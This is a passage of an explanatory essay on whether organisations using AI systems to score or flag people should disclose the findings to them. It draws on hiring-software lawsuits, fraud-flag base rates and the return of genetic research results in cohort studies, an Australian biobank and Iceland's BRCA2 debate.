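# Should AI systems that investigate people disclose their findings to those people?

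## What the question is, and the ideas needed to follow it

An AI investigation is the use of an AI system to collect or analyse information about an identified person and produce a finding about them, such as a score, flag, label or written report. Employers investigate applicants and staff this way, benefit agencies investigate claimants, and police forces investigate suspects. The person investigated is usually neither the system's user nor its customer, so the finding goes to somebody else. There is disagreement in ethics and law about whether the person investigated should also be told, and when and in what form. Medical researchers have debated a similar question for decades, because their studies repeatedly reveal facts about individual volunteers. They call telling volunteers their own findings the "return of results".

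Erin Kistler, who has worked in product and project management for about 19 years, applied for two senior jobs at PayPal in December 2025. The application form's web address contained the name of Eightfold, a company that sells recruitment software. According to her complaint in *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc*, Eightfold's software built a profile of her and scored her from 0 to 5 for PayPal. PayPal did not interview her, and she never saw a score. Eightfold told Gizmodo that the allegations have no merit (*Job Seekers Want to Know What the Hell Is Going On*).

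### Data, finding and decision

If the allegations are right, someone who wanted to be open with Kistler could have told her several things. One is the data, meaning her CV, her job history and whatever else the software had gathered. Another is the finding, which is the system's conclusion from the data, here a number between 0 and 5. A third is the decision, meaning what the employer did. The decision is the part an applicant normally learns, even if only by never hearing back.

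An Eightfold spokesman responded to critics in American Banker's *Lawsuit calls out AI hiring practices that many banks use* by saying that candidates can view and correct the résumé information in the system. One of the lawyers on the case replied that the plaintiffs never got that chance. Even if the spokesman is right, a candidate who confirms that her résumé information is accurate still knows nothing about her score.

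Tests in Privacy International's *Humanless Resources* suggest that someone who has seen a résumé can't necessarily work out the score from it. In early 2026, the campaign group set up ten identical job listings on a recruitment platform called Talenteria and sent each one an invented candidate with the same résumé. For a legal officer's job, the scores ran from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. The testers later set the platform to reject anyone who scored below 6, so the same résumé could have fallen on either side of the cutoff.

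The same finding also led to different decisions. Two candidates for a technical job scored 2.83 and went into the reject folder, while others with the same score did not. Talenteria told Privacy International that it has since changed its models and scoring logic, so these results describe an older version on a free trial. They still fairly illustrate that you can't infer each of these things from the one before it.

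Findings are also harder to correct than data. A job candidate can check a date of employment against a contract, but no such document exists for "likely to succeed in this role". In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt describe the inferences that AI systems draw about people as "non-intuitive and unverifiable", and report that legal scholars disagree about the status of such inferences.

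The most basic thing to disclose is that an investigation took place. Chad Markey, a medical student, applied to 82 hospital training programmes and came to suspect that a screening tool called Cortex was marking him down for taking medical leave. Futurism reports that he spent months running experiments to find out. The vendor denied that it had scored or ranked any applicants in that year's cycle. There may have been no finding to disclose, but an applicant in Markey's position cannot ask to see a score without knowing whether one exists.

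The labels affect what applicants are told. UK employers must tell applicants about automated decisions, which applicants can contest, according to *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026), advice from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. An employer who thinks the software only helps a human decide may therefore conclude that there is nothing to tell. In its *Key findings* on automated recruitment, the ICO reported that many employers had reasoned this way, and that some were probably wrong about what their tools were doing.

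### Who could owe the disclosure

An investigation usually involves two organisations besides the person investigated. The deployer uses the AI system and receives its findings (PayPal, in Kistler's account), and the vendor supplies the system (Eightfold).

The deployer may know little more than the applicant's score, although it seems the obvious party to disclose the findings because it made the decision and has the applicant's email address. Privacy International found that neither of the two platforms it tried explained how it turned a CV into a score, so even a willing recruiter would have had little to pass on. Some of the employers that the ICO reviewed simply referred candidates to another company's privacy policy.

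Vendors know more about the system but tend to say that they are not responsible. Workday, which faces a separate lawsuit over its hiring software, described itself in a November 2026 court filing as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports. That may well be true of the decisions, but it leaves open who is answerable for the findings. Vendors have some grounds for pointing to the customer there too, since Workday says that each customer switches on and configures the disputed features. A finding can depend on both the vendor's scoring and the customer's settings. When Privacy International added a language requirement to a job on the second platform, Manatal, the candidate's match rose from 60% to 70%, although the CV listed no language qualifications.

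Medical research has the same difficulty. One team may collect blood samples, an institution may store them, and a different team may analyse them years later. In *Changing Identities in Disclosure of Research Findings*, Postan asks which of the three should contact the donor. The second team made the finding, but it may never have met the donor and may hold only anonymised data.

Could the AI system itself owe the person anything? Current systems take their instructions from other people. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* names OpenAI, developers and users as sources of instructions, and a job applicant whose CV the model reads is normally none of these. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does recognise that a model can hurt someone in the applicant's position, since it lists sharing inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person among the mistakes an assistant might make,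 but this concerns what the model tells others rather than what it tells the applicant.

Elanor Taylor has a more basic doubt, in a passage reproduced on the commentary site downes.ca. Asking for the reasons behind a decision treats its source as a rational being, and Taylor thinks that asking this of an automated system is like asking a cloud why it rained. Even if that goes too far, a scoring model can't contact an applicant unless some organisation gives it a way to do so. An AI system might well write and send the notice, but the duty to make sure it goes out seems to belong to the deployer or the vendor.

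### Three reasons to disclose

The simplest reason for telling people what you have found out about them is that it may help them. For example, a brain scan in a study comparing imaging methods might show a tumour that the volunteer doesn't know about. *Returning Individual Research Results to Participants* (2018), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, uses this example of a secondary finding, a result that may be important to the person but lies outside the purpose of the study. The researchers can prevent serious harm with almost no sacrifice, so they have what ethicists call a duty to rescue. This duty hardly depends on who they are or what they promised, since a passer-by who saw the scan would have much the same obligation.

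This reason counts against disclosure when the news would do more harm than good, for example by causing distress or leading to unnecessary treatment. Geneticists therefore ask whether a result is actionable, meaning that the person could use it to do something about their health.

A second reason for disclosure is what the person contributed. Volunteers in a study give blood, time and private information, and it would be disrespectful to treat them as "conduits for generating scientific data", a phrase the National Academies committee quotes from the ethicists Shalowitz and Miller. Volunteers may decline their results, because people have a right not to know information about themselves. Instead of offering individual results, researchers can respect the contribution by paying volunteers, sending them the study's overall results, or making clear at the start that nobody will get individual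 results. The committee concluded that researchers who have made this clear may ethically withhold results, unless a reliable result suggests imminent danger. It found no single principle that creates an unrestricted duty to disclose, and none that removes the duty entirely.

One could stretch this second reason to cover job applicants. Kistler's lawyers allege that Eightfold keeps applicants' data and can use it to evaluate other people, which would make every applicant a contributor of sorts. But while a summary of overall hiring statistics might satisfy a research volunteer, it would be a poor answer to an applicant who wants to know why she was turned down.

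A third reason, which covers what she wants, is that people must be able to answer a charge. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh begins *The Right to Explanation* with Josef K., the man in Kafka's *The Trial* whom the authorities arrest and execute without ever telling him the accusation. He cannot show that it is false, and he could not have avoided it by behaving differently, because he does not know the rules. He lacks what Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes having a say in the rules, being able to plan around them, and being able to hold decision-makers to account for their mistakes. She thinks people have a strong claim to it wherever they cannot realistically avoid an institution that has power over them, whether that is a court or a private employer. She gives the real example of teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a statistical model rated them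 poorly and could find nobody to explain why. Kistler made the same complaint to the *New York Times*, as quoted by AfroTech: "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues."

Vredenburgh holds that a right to explanation exists only if the interest behind it is weighty, explanations protect that interest better than the alternatives would, and the burden is tolerable. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that a general right of this kind is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted, according to the research group MINT's summary of their article, *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*. Vredenburgh conceded in an interview for Stanford HAI, *HAI Fellow Kate Vredenburgh* (2020), that an employer might owe rejected applicants only a general explanation.

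Some of these objections weaken the case for disclosure less than the case for explanation. Telling an applicant that she scored 2 out of 5 is easy, even when nobody can explain how the software produced the score. But she cannot do much with the number alone. Courts have begun to decide, in other fields, how much more a person needs to know before she can contest such a result.

Genetics rests mainly on the first two reasons and legal fairness on the third, and these reasons lead to opposite conclusions when a finding is doubtful. Postan reports that most guidance on research results requires a finding to be valid before anyone offers it to the participant. This makes sense if the aim is to help, because a wrong result helps nobody. But if the finding is an accusation that somebody is about to act on, the accused most needs to see it when it is wrong. The right not to know also works differently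 for accusations. A volunteer can choose not to hear about a disease risk, but a claimant who would rather not hear about a fraud flag may lose the benefit anyway.

### Variants, risks and biobanks

A few terms from genetics will come up repeatedly. A genetic variant is a place in a person's DNA where the sequence differs from the one most people carry. Everyone has many variants, and most do nothing noticeable, but some raise or lower the chance of a disease.

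A raised chance of developing a disease is a risk, not a diagnosis, which is a judgment that the person has the disease now. Suppose 5 in 100 people develop an illness, but 15 in 100 carriers of a certain genetic variant do. The variant triples the risk, but 85 in 100 carriers will never fall ill. Fraud flags and hiring scores are nearly always closer to risks, though people can easily read them as diagnoses. They are based on a person's resemblance to people who cheated or people who did well in the job.

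A biobank is an organised store of blood, saliva or tissue from many people, usually linked to their health records. Researchers can use it for studies that nobody had planned when the donors gave their samples.

### How often a flag is right

A test that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 1% of 100,000 benefit claimants have committed fraud, an AI system that catches 90% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else will flag 900 fraudsters and 4,950 innocent people.

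There are 1,000 fraudsters, so the system flags 900 of them and misses 100. There are 99,000 honest claimants, and 5% of those is 4,950. The agency now has a list of 5,850 names, and 900 of them belong there:

900 / (900 + 4,950) = 15.4%

This share, the proportion of flagged people for whom the flag is correct, is the positive predictive value. The other 4,950 are false positives. They outnumber the real fraudsters by more than five to one because there were so many more honest people to make mistakes about. The result depends heavily on how common fraud is to begin with, even if the system itself stays exactly the same:

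| Claimants who committed fraud | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |

The middle row shows why the wording of a disclosure matters. A letter telling all 5,850 people that they have committed fraud would be false for 4,950 of them. If the letter were about a disease instead, it would frighten 4,950 healthy people, so a doctor has good reason to run a second, more precise test before writing to anyone.

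The same row is a defence for the accused, if they know about it. Going by the flag alone, there is an 85% chance that a flagged claimant is honest. An official who has heard that the system catches nine fraudsters in ten may see the case quite differently. The vendor could also truthfully advertise that the system classifies 95% of claimants correctly, although a system that never flagged anybody would get 99% right. Learning that you have been flagged is therefore of limited use unless you also learn how often such flags are correct. Sometimes nobody knows this. For example, an employer does not find out how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job, so it cannot directly count the good ones it lost.

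Disclosure can raise the positive predictive value. Suppose the agency writes to all 5,850 people and asks for their side, and four in five of the honest ones clear themselves with a payslip or a bank statement. That removes 3,960 names. If none of the fraudsters clears themselves, the list now holds 900 correct flags and 990 wrong ones, and the positive predictive value has risen from 15% to 48%. But the fraudsters get the letter too, and some will use the time to move money or destroy records, a risk that doesn't arise when a geneticist tells a volunteer about a variant.

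## Genetic cohort studies: how researchers came to offer results, and where they drew the line

A cohort study follows a large group of volunteers for years to learn who falls ill and why. Many now sequence the volunteers' DNA, reading either the whole genome or the small part that codes for proteins. The Jackson Heart Study, which enrolled about 5,300 African American adults in Mississippi, at first had a policy of not telling participants their genetic results. It now offers results, along with counselling and a confirmatory test. In *Recommendations for return of secondary genomic findings in observational cohort studies* (2026), Kullo, Horowitz and colleagues describe the same change across the field.

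Volunteers in genetic cohort studies are in an easier position than a job applicant with a hidden score, because a researcher who finds a harmful variant has no reason to use it against them. The debate could therefore concentrate on whether telling volunteers would help them. Even so, the debate took decades, and most researchers still offer only a narrow set of findings.

### From general conditions to a list of genes

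The idea of offering participants their results is older than cheap sequencing. Wolf and Green (2023), in *Return of Results in Genomic Research Using Large-Scale or Whole Genome Sequencing*, trace it to a 1980 article by Reilly, who wanted ethics boards to ask every investigator which findings would require telling a volunteer immediately. In 1999 the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission set conditions for disclosure that later groups mostly repeated. The finding had to be valid, confirmed and important to the person's health, and a treatment or other remedy had to be readily available.

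A working group of the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), part of the US National Institutes of Health, updated this advice in 2010. Its members considered a result actionable if it could lead to prevention, monitoring or earlier diagnosis, as well as treatment, so even a healthy volunteer could have one. They also said that the obligation to offer results would not ordinarily last beyond the study's funding.

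Researchers still had to judge each finding for themselves, and whole-genome sequencing gave them far more findings to judge. In 2013 the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG) replaced much of that judgment with a list of 56 genes. A laboratory that sequenced a patient for any medical reason was also to report harmful variants in those genes, even if they were unrelated to the patient's complaint. Most of the genes affect the risk of cancer or heart disease. The list had grown to 81 genes by 2023, and ACMG (2025) added three more in July 2025, bringing the total to 84.

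ACMG wrote the list for clinics and left researchers to decide with their own ethics boards, but many studies adopted it because it was convenient. In 2014 two research networks, CSER and eMERGE, turned the idea into a general rule. Researchers should at least offer important, well-established findings that the volunteer can act on (the "floor"), and may return anything up to the entire genome if it suits the study (the "ceiling").

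Returning results was also sometimes a condition of funding. According to *Studying the impact of translational genomic research*, the institute that funded eMERGE required it to return several kinds of result to find out how useful they were for patient care.

In its 2018 report, the National Academies committee asked researchers to consider routinely whether and how to return individual results. Revised US research rules from the same year require researchers to tell volunteers, when asking for consent, whether they will receive clinically relevant results, though researchers can comply by telling volunteers that they won't.

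Kullo and colleagues now consider it settled that researchers should return actionable findings, and think the remaining problem is how to do it fairly and at scale. They may be a little too confident. Their recommendations came from a single workshop in 2024, which they acknowledge may not have captured all the disagreement. Several of them also advise or part-own genetics companies. UK Biobank, which holds genetic data on nearly half a million people, decided not to return any genomic results.

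### The case for telling volunteers, and the objections

Kullo and colleagues base the case for offering results on reciprocity, transparency and the duty to rescue. Reciprocity means giving volunteers something in return for what they contribute. Transparency means not withholding what volunteers would reasonably want to know, which matters most when researchers stay in touch with them for decades.

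The duty to rescue applies when a researcher comes across clear evidence of a probable, serious and treatable condition. The 2014 statement added that researchers have no "duty to hunt" for such evidence. An expert needs about 20 minutes on average, and sometimes hours, to decide whether a suspicious variant causes disease. If 8% of 100,000 volunteers had a variant that needed this review, the same share as in an Australian study described below, the reviews would take about 2,700 hours, or a year and a half of one person's full-time work. A small research group could not spare that time, though a national biobank probably could, and several large programmes have chosen to search for such evidence. An employer or benefits agency could hardly claim the same exemption, since it uses an AI system precisely to look for something about the person.

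Richardson and Belsky, as summarised by Wolf and Green, argue that a researcher owes a volunteer more than a passer-by would, because the volunteer has given the researcher partial access to their body and medical records. In return, they say, the researcher takes on a partial duty of care, which is weaker than a doctor's but covers information the volunteer needs to look after their health.

The most practical objection is cost. The National Institutes of Health has set up a central service that identifies findings, takes a new sample, confirms the result and provides counselling. Estimates of the cost range from $26 to $83 per person sequenced. If 3% have something to report, that is roughly $900 to $2,800 for each person who receives a result. Counsellors are also scarce, and some Americans have waited up to four years for genetics services.

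Kullo and colleagues reply that many results don't need a specialist. When study assistants told people their results for APOL1, a gene that affects the risk of kidney disease, over 95% were satisfied, and fewer than 1 in 200 accepted a free session with a genetic counsellor. Results for cancer genes take more specialist time, with a counsellor typically spending 30 to 60 minutes on each disclosure. Disclosure also creates work outside the study. Graham, Hallowell and colleagues (2021), in *Taking it to the bank*, point out that volunteers with worrying results go to their doctors, and a large influx could strain a health service everybody else relies on.

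Volunteers may also mistake research for medical care, which ethicists call the therapeutic misconception. Wolf and Green answer that a returned result should prompt the person to see a doctor, who then takes over. That works well enough for people who receive a result, but the larger danger may be to the other 97%. They could take silence to mean they are healthy, even though research sequencing can miss variants that a clinical test would catch. Kullo and colleagues want researchers to explain this when they ask for consent, but volunteers may not remember it years later.

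Researchers face legal risk whether or not they disclose their findings. In the Grimes case, parents in Baltimore sued researchers who were comparing ways of reducing lead paint in homes, partly because the researchers had not promptly told them that their children's blood contained too much lead. Wolf and Green take the Maryland court's decision as support for a duty to warn, although critics have questioned the decision on other grounds. But 65 of the 113 genomics professionals who answered the survey in *To disclose, or not to disclose?* called liability for harm caused by disclosure a major barrier.

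As more researchers return results, a volunteer who heard nothing and later became ill can more easily argue that the study fell below the normal standard. Kullo and colleagues hope that shared guidelines will reduce this risk by settling what volunteers can expect. Guidelines should protect the researchers who follow them, but they could leave those who cannot afford to follow them more exposed to such claims.

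Researchers also feared that bad news would distress people, although most studies have found the distress small and short-lived. Volunteers worry that their results could affect their insurance and jobs. US law limits genetic discrimination but doesn't end it, and Wolf and Green warn that police and immigration authorities could also use genomic data. So even in genetics, someone may refuse a result because of what others could do with it.

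### What counts as actionable

ClinGen, a project that assesses the evidence linking genes to disease, rates actionability on several scales. Its reviewers consider how severe the disease is, how likely a carrier is to get it, how well the available intervention works, how much it burdens the patient, and how strong the evidence is for all of this. A deadly disease can therefore rate poorly if nothing prevents it or if the only prevention is drastic surgery.

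ACMG's working group votes on each gene. *ACMG SF v3.3 list for reporting of secondary findings* (Lee, Abul-Husn and colleagues, 2025) explains that the group based its latest choices on similar considerations. Harmful variants in the gene RUNX1 can lead to blood cancers, which affected 62% of the families in one long-running study. The group still left RUNX1 off the list. The study had recruited families because they showed signs of the disease, so the risk to carriers in the general population is unknown. There is also little evidence that regular blood counts would help.

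The group did add ABCD1, but only for some carriers. This gene is on the X chromosome, of which men usually have one copy and women two. Men and boys with a harmful variant can develop a progressive brain disease that doctors can treat if they catch it early. Women with one harmful copy are more likely to develop a different condition, with stiff muscles and bladder problems, that no treatment can slow. The group therefore recommended that laboratories report the variant in men and boys but not in women with one harmful copy.

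A brother and sister could thus carry the same variant, and only the brother would hear about it. The sister might well want to know, for example if she is planning to have children, but the working group avoids reporting findings merely to inform decisions about having children. In an early study that Wolf and Green cite, most volunteers wanted to hear all incidental genetic findings, whether or not they could act on them.

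It is even harder to decide whether to return polygenic risk scores, which closely resemble the scores that AI systems give people. A polygenic risk score adds up the small effects of many common variants to estimate someone's chance of a disease. These scores work less well for people without European ancestry, and for many diseases it is unclear what a doctor should do with them. Researchers have not agreed on when to return them, although eMERGE has already returned them to about 23,840 people.

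### Why uncertain variants stay in the file

Laboratories sort variants into five classes, from benign to pathogenic (disease-causing). The middle class is the variant of uncertain significance. The probability that such a variant causes disease can be anywhere from 10% to 90%, according to *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance* (Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues, 2026). When laboratories later reclassify these variants, 75% to 95% move towards benign. Telling every carrier would therefore mostly produce false alarms, and a doctor who misread the result might start unnecessary treatment.

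ACMG gives different advice for people who are already ill. If a patient is losing their sight and has an uncertain variant in a gene for inherited eye disease, the laboratory should report it. The symptoms make the variant more likely to matter, and doctors can test relatives to see whether the variant and the disease occur together in the family. A healthy volunteer has no symptoms to raise that probability, and the same calculation applies to the fraud flags.

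Withholding uncertain variants affects people from underrepresented ancestries more, because the databases contain fewer people like them and so more of their variants are uncertain. In a survey of 828 people by Mighton and colleagues, patients and their advocates generally favoured reporting uncertain variants in more situations than clinicians and laboratory staff did, although only 36 of the respondents were patients or advocates. One laboratory compromised in a population screening study by reporting only the uncertain variants closest to the pathogenic end of the scale.

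Not telling a participant about an uncertain genetic variant is easier to defend than not telling someone about a doubtful accusation, because other people might act on the accusation but nobody else acts on the variant.

### Checking the result first

Even a variant with a clear meaning may turn out to belong to somebody else, because research laboratories don't always track samples as strictly as clinical ones. American clinical laboratories need certification under a law called the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments, and uncertified ones may not provide results for diagnosis or treatment. *Returning individual research results in international direct-to-participant genomic research* lists three ways for a study to comply:

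- It can do all its sequencing in a certified laboratory.
- It can sequence in a research laboratory and have a certified one confirm a result before anybody tells the volunteer.
- It can tell the volunteer about the unconfirmed result and advise them to have a certified laboratory check it before they or their doctor rely on it.

Some commentators reject the last route, and some ethics boards believe that only certified results are lawful to share. Wolf and Green think these boards misread the law. They add that research laboratories can have excellent quality controls, and that an alert doesn't need to meet the standard of a diagnosis. Their legal point is persuasive, but large programmes have tended to add more checks. All of Us, a US national cohort, first obtained permission to return results with a "research-only" label. It later switched to clinical testing for everyone with an actionable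 variant, at considerable expense.

Confirming a result before disclosing it spares people false alarms, but it often requires a second blood sample, and a volunteer who is asked for one can guess that the researchers found something. Researchers therefore need to have asked whether the person wants to know before they request the sample.

### Four ways of asking for consent

With full consent at enrolment, researchers explain to the volunteer what kinds of finding might appear, how a laboratory would confirm them, and what they could mean for relatives and insurance. The volunteer decides whether to be told about such findings, and the researchers follow that decision if a result appears. This is thorough, but it asks people to decide about illnesses that most of them will never have, and years may pass before anyone acts on the answer.

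In staged consent, volunteers get a short explanation at enrolment and a detailed one when results are ready. Many studies also use tiers, which let volunteers choose among broad categories, such as treatable and untreatable conditions, instead of considering 84 genes one by one. The weakness of staged consent is that asking "do you want to know?" after finding something reveals that there is something to know. The 2014 statement therefore recommended asking what people would want if researchers found something.

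*The Estonian Biobank's journey from biobanking to personalized medicine* (Milani, Alver and colleagues, 2025) describes another way to avoid this problem. The biobank invites selected people to join a new study that offers genetic results and counselling. The invitation doesn't mention any high-risk finding, though a suspicious person may still wonder why the biobank picked them. Only those who sign a consent form learn their result. Before disclosing serious variants, such as those in the breast cancer genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, staff take a second blood sample and check it by a different method.

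Dynamic consent lets volunteers record their preferences on a website and revise them at any time, for example after a relative falls ill. This suits long studies, but it works only for people who have internet access and keep logging in.

The last model is consent to no feedback. UK Biobank tells volunteers when they join that they won't receive findings from research on their data. Graham and colleagues defend this by arguing that someone who understands the terms and joins anyway has entrusted the biobank with their data but not their health, so the biobank respects their wishes by keeping the data safe. The argument seems sound for a biobank, because people lose nothing by declining to join. It would be much weaker for a job application with a similar clause, because an applicant who objects has to give up a chance at the job.

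### One cancer-gene result, from blood sample to letter

In early 2018 the Tasmanian Ophthalmic Biobank recruited adults without eye disease, partly through local newspapers, for research into eye disease. One of them had a BRCA2 variant that raises the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. *Opportunistic genomic screening of healthy controls in an Australian biobank* (Mitchell, Young and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in enough detail to follow this person's result, but not to identify them.

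The volunteer gave blood, let the biobank see their medical records and agreed to hear about genetic results. An accredited laboratory sequenced the genome. Software then searched the genes on ACMG's list for variants that a public database classed as harmful or that looked damaging. The team used a copy of the database from August 2021, at least three and a half years after the volunteer enrolled.

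A specialist weighed the evidence on the BRCA2 variant and presented it to a committee of geneticists, counsellors and other experts, who approved returning the result. The biobank looked up whose sample it was only after that approval. Staff checked that the person was still alive and that the hospital records didn't already mention the variant. They then sent a letter saying that research results were available and whom to contact about them, and phoned anyone who didn't reply.

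After the person chose to hear the result, a biobank doctor or genetic counsellor gave it to them and advised them to have a diagnostic laboratory confirm it on a fresh sample. The researchers then referred them to a genetics clinic, but could not find out whether anyone they referred went.

Most of the biobank's other volunteers dropped out of the process somewhere along the way:

| Stage | People |
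|---|---|
| Laboratory sequenced their genome | 1,057 |
| Software found a possible variant of interest | 86 |
| Specialists reviewed the variant | 73 |
| Committee judged it harmful or probably harmful | 38 |
| Biobank sent a letter | 28 |
| Person received the result | 27 |
| Result was news to them | 21 |
| Person accepted a referral to a genetics clinic | 10 |

The experts rejected nearly half of the variants they reviewed, so writing to everyone the software had picked out would have needlessly alarmed dozens of people. Death was the other large obstacle, because the volunteers were 64 on average. Seven of the 86 had died before the review, and another six of the 38 died before the letters went out. Five more had not agreed to receive results, and nobody interpreted their variants, so even the researchers don't know what those variants mean.

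### How many people have a result, and what they do with it

The Tasmanian team found something to report in 3.6% of volunteers. This is in line with large programmes, where 3 to 4% of people carry a harmful variant in a gene on ACMG's list. MyCode, a project of the Geisinger health system in Pennsylvania, has the most experience. It has sequenced over 230,000 people and returned results to more than 5,000. Kullo and colleagues report that 70% of those eligible received recommended care, such as extra screening, and that 13% received a relevant new diagnosis.

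People nearly always accept their genetic results when the choice is easy. In eMERGE, 4,664 participants could choose which results to receive, and 94.5% chose all of them. The rest most often declined results about unpreventable diseases that begin in adulthood. In Tasmania, all 27 people the biobank reached wanted their result.

Interest drops once people have to do something. Of the 21 Tasmanians who learned something new, ten accepted the referral, four had the information sent to their family doctor and seven wanted no further checks. Many people in other studies never answer the letter, and it is hard to tell whether they are refusing, have moved house or have more urgent concerns. MyCode's figure may be higher partly because it belongs to the health system that treats its participants. Judging a disclosure rule by the number of letters sent will therefore overstate how many people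 it helps.

Estonia has gone furthest in making results easy to get. Its biobank covers 212,000 people, about a fifth of the country's adults. In June 2024 it opened an online portal called MyGenome to all of them, and by April 2025 more than 100,000 had logged in and chosen which results they wanted. They can see their estimated risk of type 2 diabetes and coronary artery disease, with a graph showing how the estimate changes if they lose weight or stop smoking. The portal also covers reactions to medicines, ancestry and how fast the person breaks down caffeine. Milani and colleagues think a portal suits results that don't require a face-to-face conversation. The biobank has handled variants like those in BRCA2 through counselling.

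There is some evidence that these disclosures improve health. In an Estonian trial, researchers randomly assigned 507 middle-aged people with high polygenic scores for coronary artery disease to receive counselling about their risk straight away, and 511 to wait until the end. Those counselled first were more likely to start taking statins, and their cholesterol fell further. In a separate study, 109 women took part after the biobank found a breast cancer variant in their DNA. Six turned out to have cancer, and five of the six were too young for the national screening programme. This study had no comparison group, but those five probably would not have had a mammogram so soon otherwise.

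### When a stranger makes the finding

Under the 2014 statement, secondary users (outside researchers who reuse a study's data) should report an important finding to the original investigators but need not contact the volunteer. This is sensible because the biobank or original team holds volunteers' addresses and knows what each person agreed to. It also keeps a volunteer from hearing the same news from several research groups.

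Graham and colleagues go further and argue that secondary researchers have no obligation to disclose individual findings, because volunteers have entrusted them with data for the public good and not with their health. A data scientist who uses chest scans to train a machine-learning system, for example, could not recognise a tumour, and Graham and colleagues think that requiring the scientist to hire a radiologist to check every scan would be too demanding. They also doubt that the duty to rescue applies in most such cases, because finding the volunteer is difficult and the scan may be years old. But these are mainly reasons against searching for findings or tracking people down, and they hardly excuse a researcher who notices something serious from emailing the biobank.

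Even after that email, the volunteer may never hear about the finding. The NHLBI group advised that the original investigators' obligation ordinarily ends when their funding does, and secondary users often work on data from studies that finished long ago. A finding could then reach someone who has the volunteer's address but no duty to write and no money to do so. Kullo and colleagues favour central services within institutions, which could take over contacting volunteers if those services outlast individual grants.

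A hiring vendor such as Eightfold is in roughly the secondary researcher's position, and it already passes its findings to the employer. But the genetic rule works only if whoever receives a finding has a duty to tell the person it concerns, and an employer may not think it has one.

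## Iceland: findings about people who never gave a sample

In Iceland, the company deCODE Genetics can work out that people probably carry a dangerous genetic variant even if they have never had any contact with the company. Unlike volunteers in cohort studies, these people have not given a sample or signed a consent form. deCODE has worked in Reykjavik since 1996 and is owned by the drug company Amgen. More than 160,000 Icelanders, nearly half the population, have taken part in its research.

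The dispute is mainly about one variant of BRCA2, which is missing five letters of DNA. About 0.7% of Icelanders, or 2,000 to 2,500 people, carry it, according to a government working group's report, *Nýting erfðaupplýsinga í einstaklingsmiðuðum forvörnum* (Velferðarráðuneytið, Iceland's welfare ministry, 2018). A woman with the variant has about a 70% chance of getting breast cancer in her lifetime, compared with 12% for women generally. Male carriers have a raised risk of prostate cancer. Carriers can act on the finding by having extra screening or preventive surgery.

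### Inferring a variant from relatives

deCODE starts with volunteers whose whole genome it has read, of whom there were over 40,000 by 2018. It can see directly which of them have the missing letters. For another 110,000 or so, it has results from a cheaper test that reads only scattered positions in the genome.

The company can infer much of what the cheaper test doesn't cover. According to Vísindavefurinn, an Icelandic science website, carriers of this variant all inherited it from a common ancestor. They also inherited some of the neighbouring DNA, so a volunteer whose test shows the same neighbouring DNA very probably has the variant too. Geneticists call this kind of inference imputation.

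The last step extends the calculation to people who never gave a sample. deCODE's genealogical database covers almost everyone born in Iceland in the past two centuries and about 95% of the links between parents and children, according to *The BARD1 Cys557Ser Variant and Breast Cancer Risk in Iceland*. A carrier passes the variant to each child with a probability of one half. Suppose a woman has never given a sample, but her mother is a known carrier. Her own chance is 50%. Now suppose that three of her children have given samples and none of them has the variant. If she were a carrier, that would happen only one time in eight, so her chance falls to:

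(0.5 × 1/8) / (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5) = 11%

If one of a woman's children has the variant and their father does not, she is almost certainly a carrier, although nobody has tested her.

The finding about someone who never gave a sample is therefore a probability, from slight to nearly certain depending on which relatives took part. deCODE has said that it can calculate with some accuracy who most of the carriers are. Mistakes in the family tree would lead to wrong results. *Web-based return of BRCA2 research results* (Stefansdottir, Thorolfsdottir and colleagues, 2020) reports that when the National University Hospital tested carriers' relatives, it came across a few cases in which a recorded parent was apparently not the biological one.

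### The campaign to warn carriers

In 2011 Iceland's Directorate of Health considered whether to warn several hundred women about their BRCA variants. Some had given blood to deCODE, and the company could identify others only through their relatives. The Directorate decided not to warn them. It wanted new consent and a new blood test first, because deCODE had never led donors to expect individual results. It also doubted that everyone would want to know, and feared that unexpected calls would damage trust in researchers. The health service would need to be ready to counsel the women, and insurers might later ask to see their medical records.

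Two years later, deCODE and its partners asked the data protection authority for permission to impute the genotypes of about 280,000 Icelanders the company had not tested, and to link the results to their health records. The authority refused because these people had never consented. It later let deCODE run the calculation internally, as long as the results were neither stored nor accessible. This account comes from a GenomeWeb news article that the authority, Persónuvernd (2018), republished.

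Kári Stefánsson, who led deCODE, compared the carriers to people lost in the highlands. Iceland sends out search parties without asking the missing person's permission, and Stefánsson thought the carriers deserved the same. "You just don't let people die young if you can help it, period!" he said in Rainforest Journalism Fund's *The Right Not to Know* (2018).

It is less safe to assume that a BRCA2 carrier wants to be warned than that a lost hiker wants to be found. The carrier's danger is also spread over decades, which usually leaves time to ask. Stefánsson answered that it would be hard to find a woman dying of a BRCA2 cancer who would have preferred not to know. That may be true, but it leaves out carriers who never develop cancer, and even some of those who do have mixed feelings. Erna Ingibergsdóttir, a carrier, learned in 2015 that she had breast cancer, which only one of her relatives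 was known to have had. She had a double mastectomy and chemotherapy. She said that if she had known about the variant earlier, she might not have had her two younger children.

In December 2016 the health minister appointed the working group, which included Stefánsson until he resigned the following August. One option was a public information campaign, after which the authorities would contact every carrier who had not opted out. The group concluded that data protection law did not allow this. It also doubted that parliament could permit it with a special law, because the constitution protects people's health information.

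The group thought that probably few carriers of a harmful BRCA1 or BRCA2 variant were unaware of it. This is hard to reconcile with its own figures. Only about 600 of an estimated 2,700 to 3,200 carriers had learned their status from the hospital. Some of the others were children, but surely not most.

### What silence may cost

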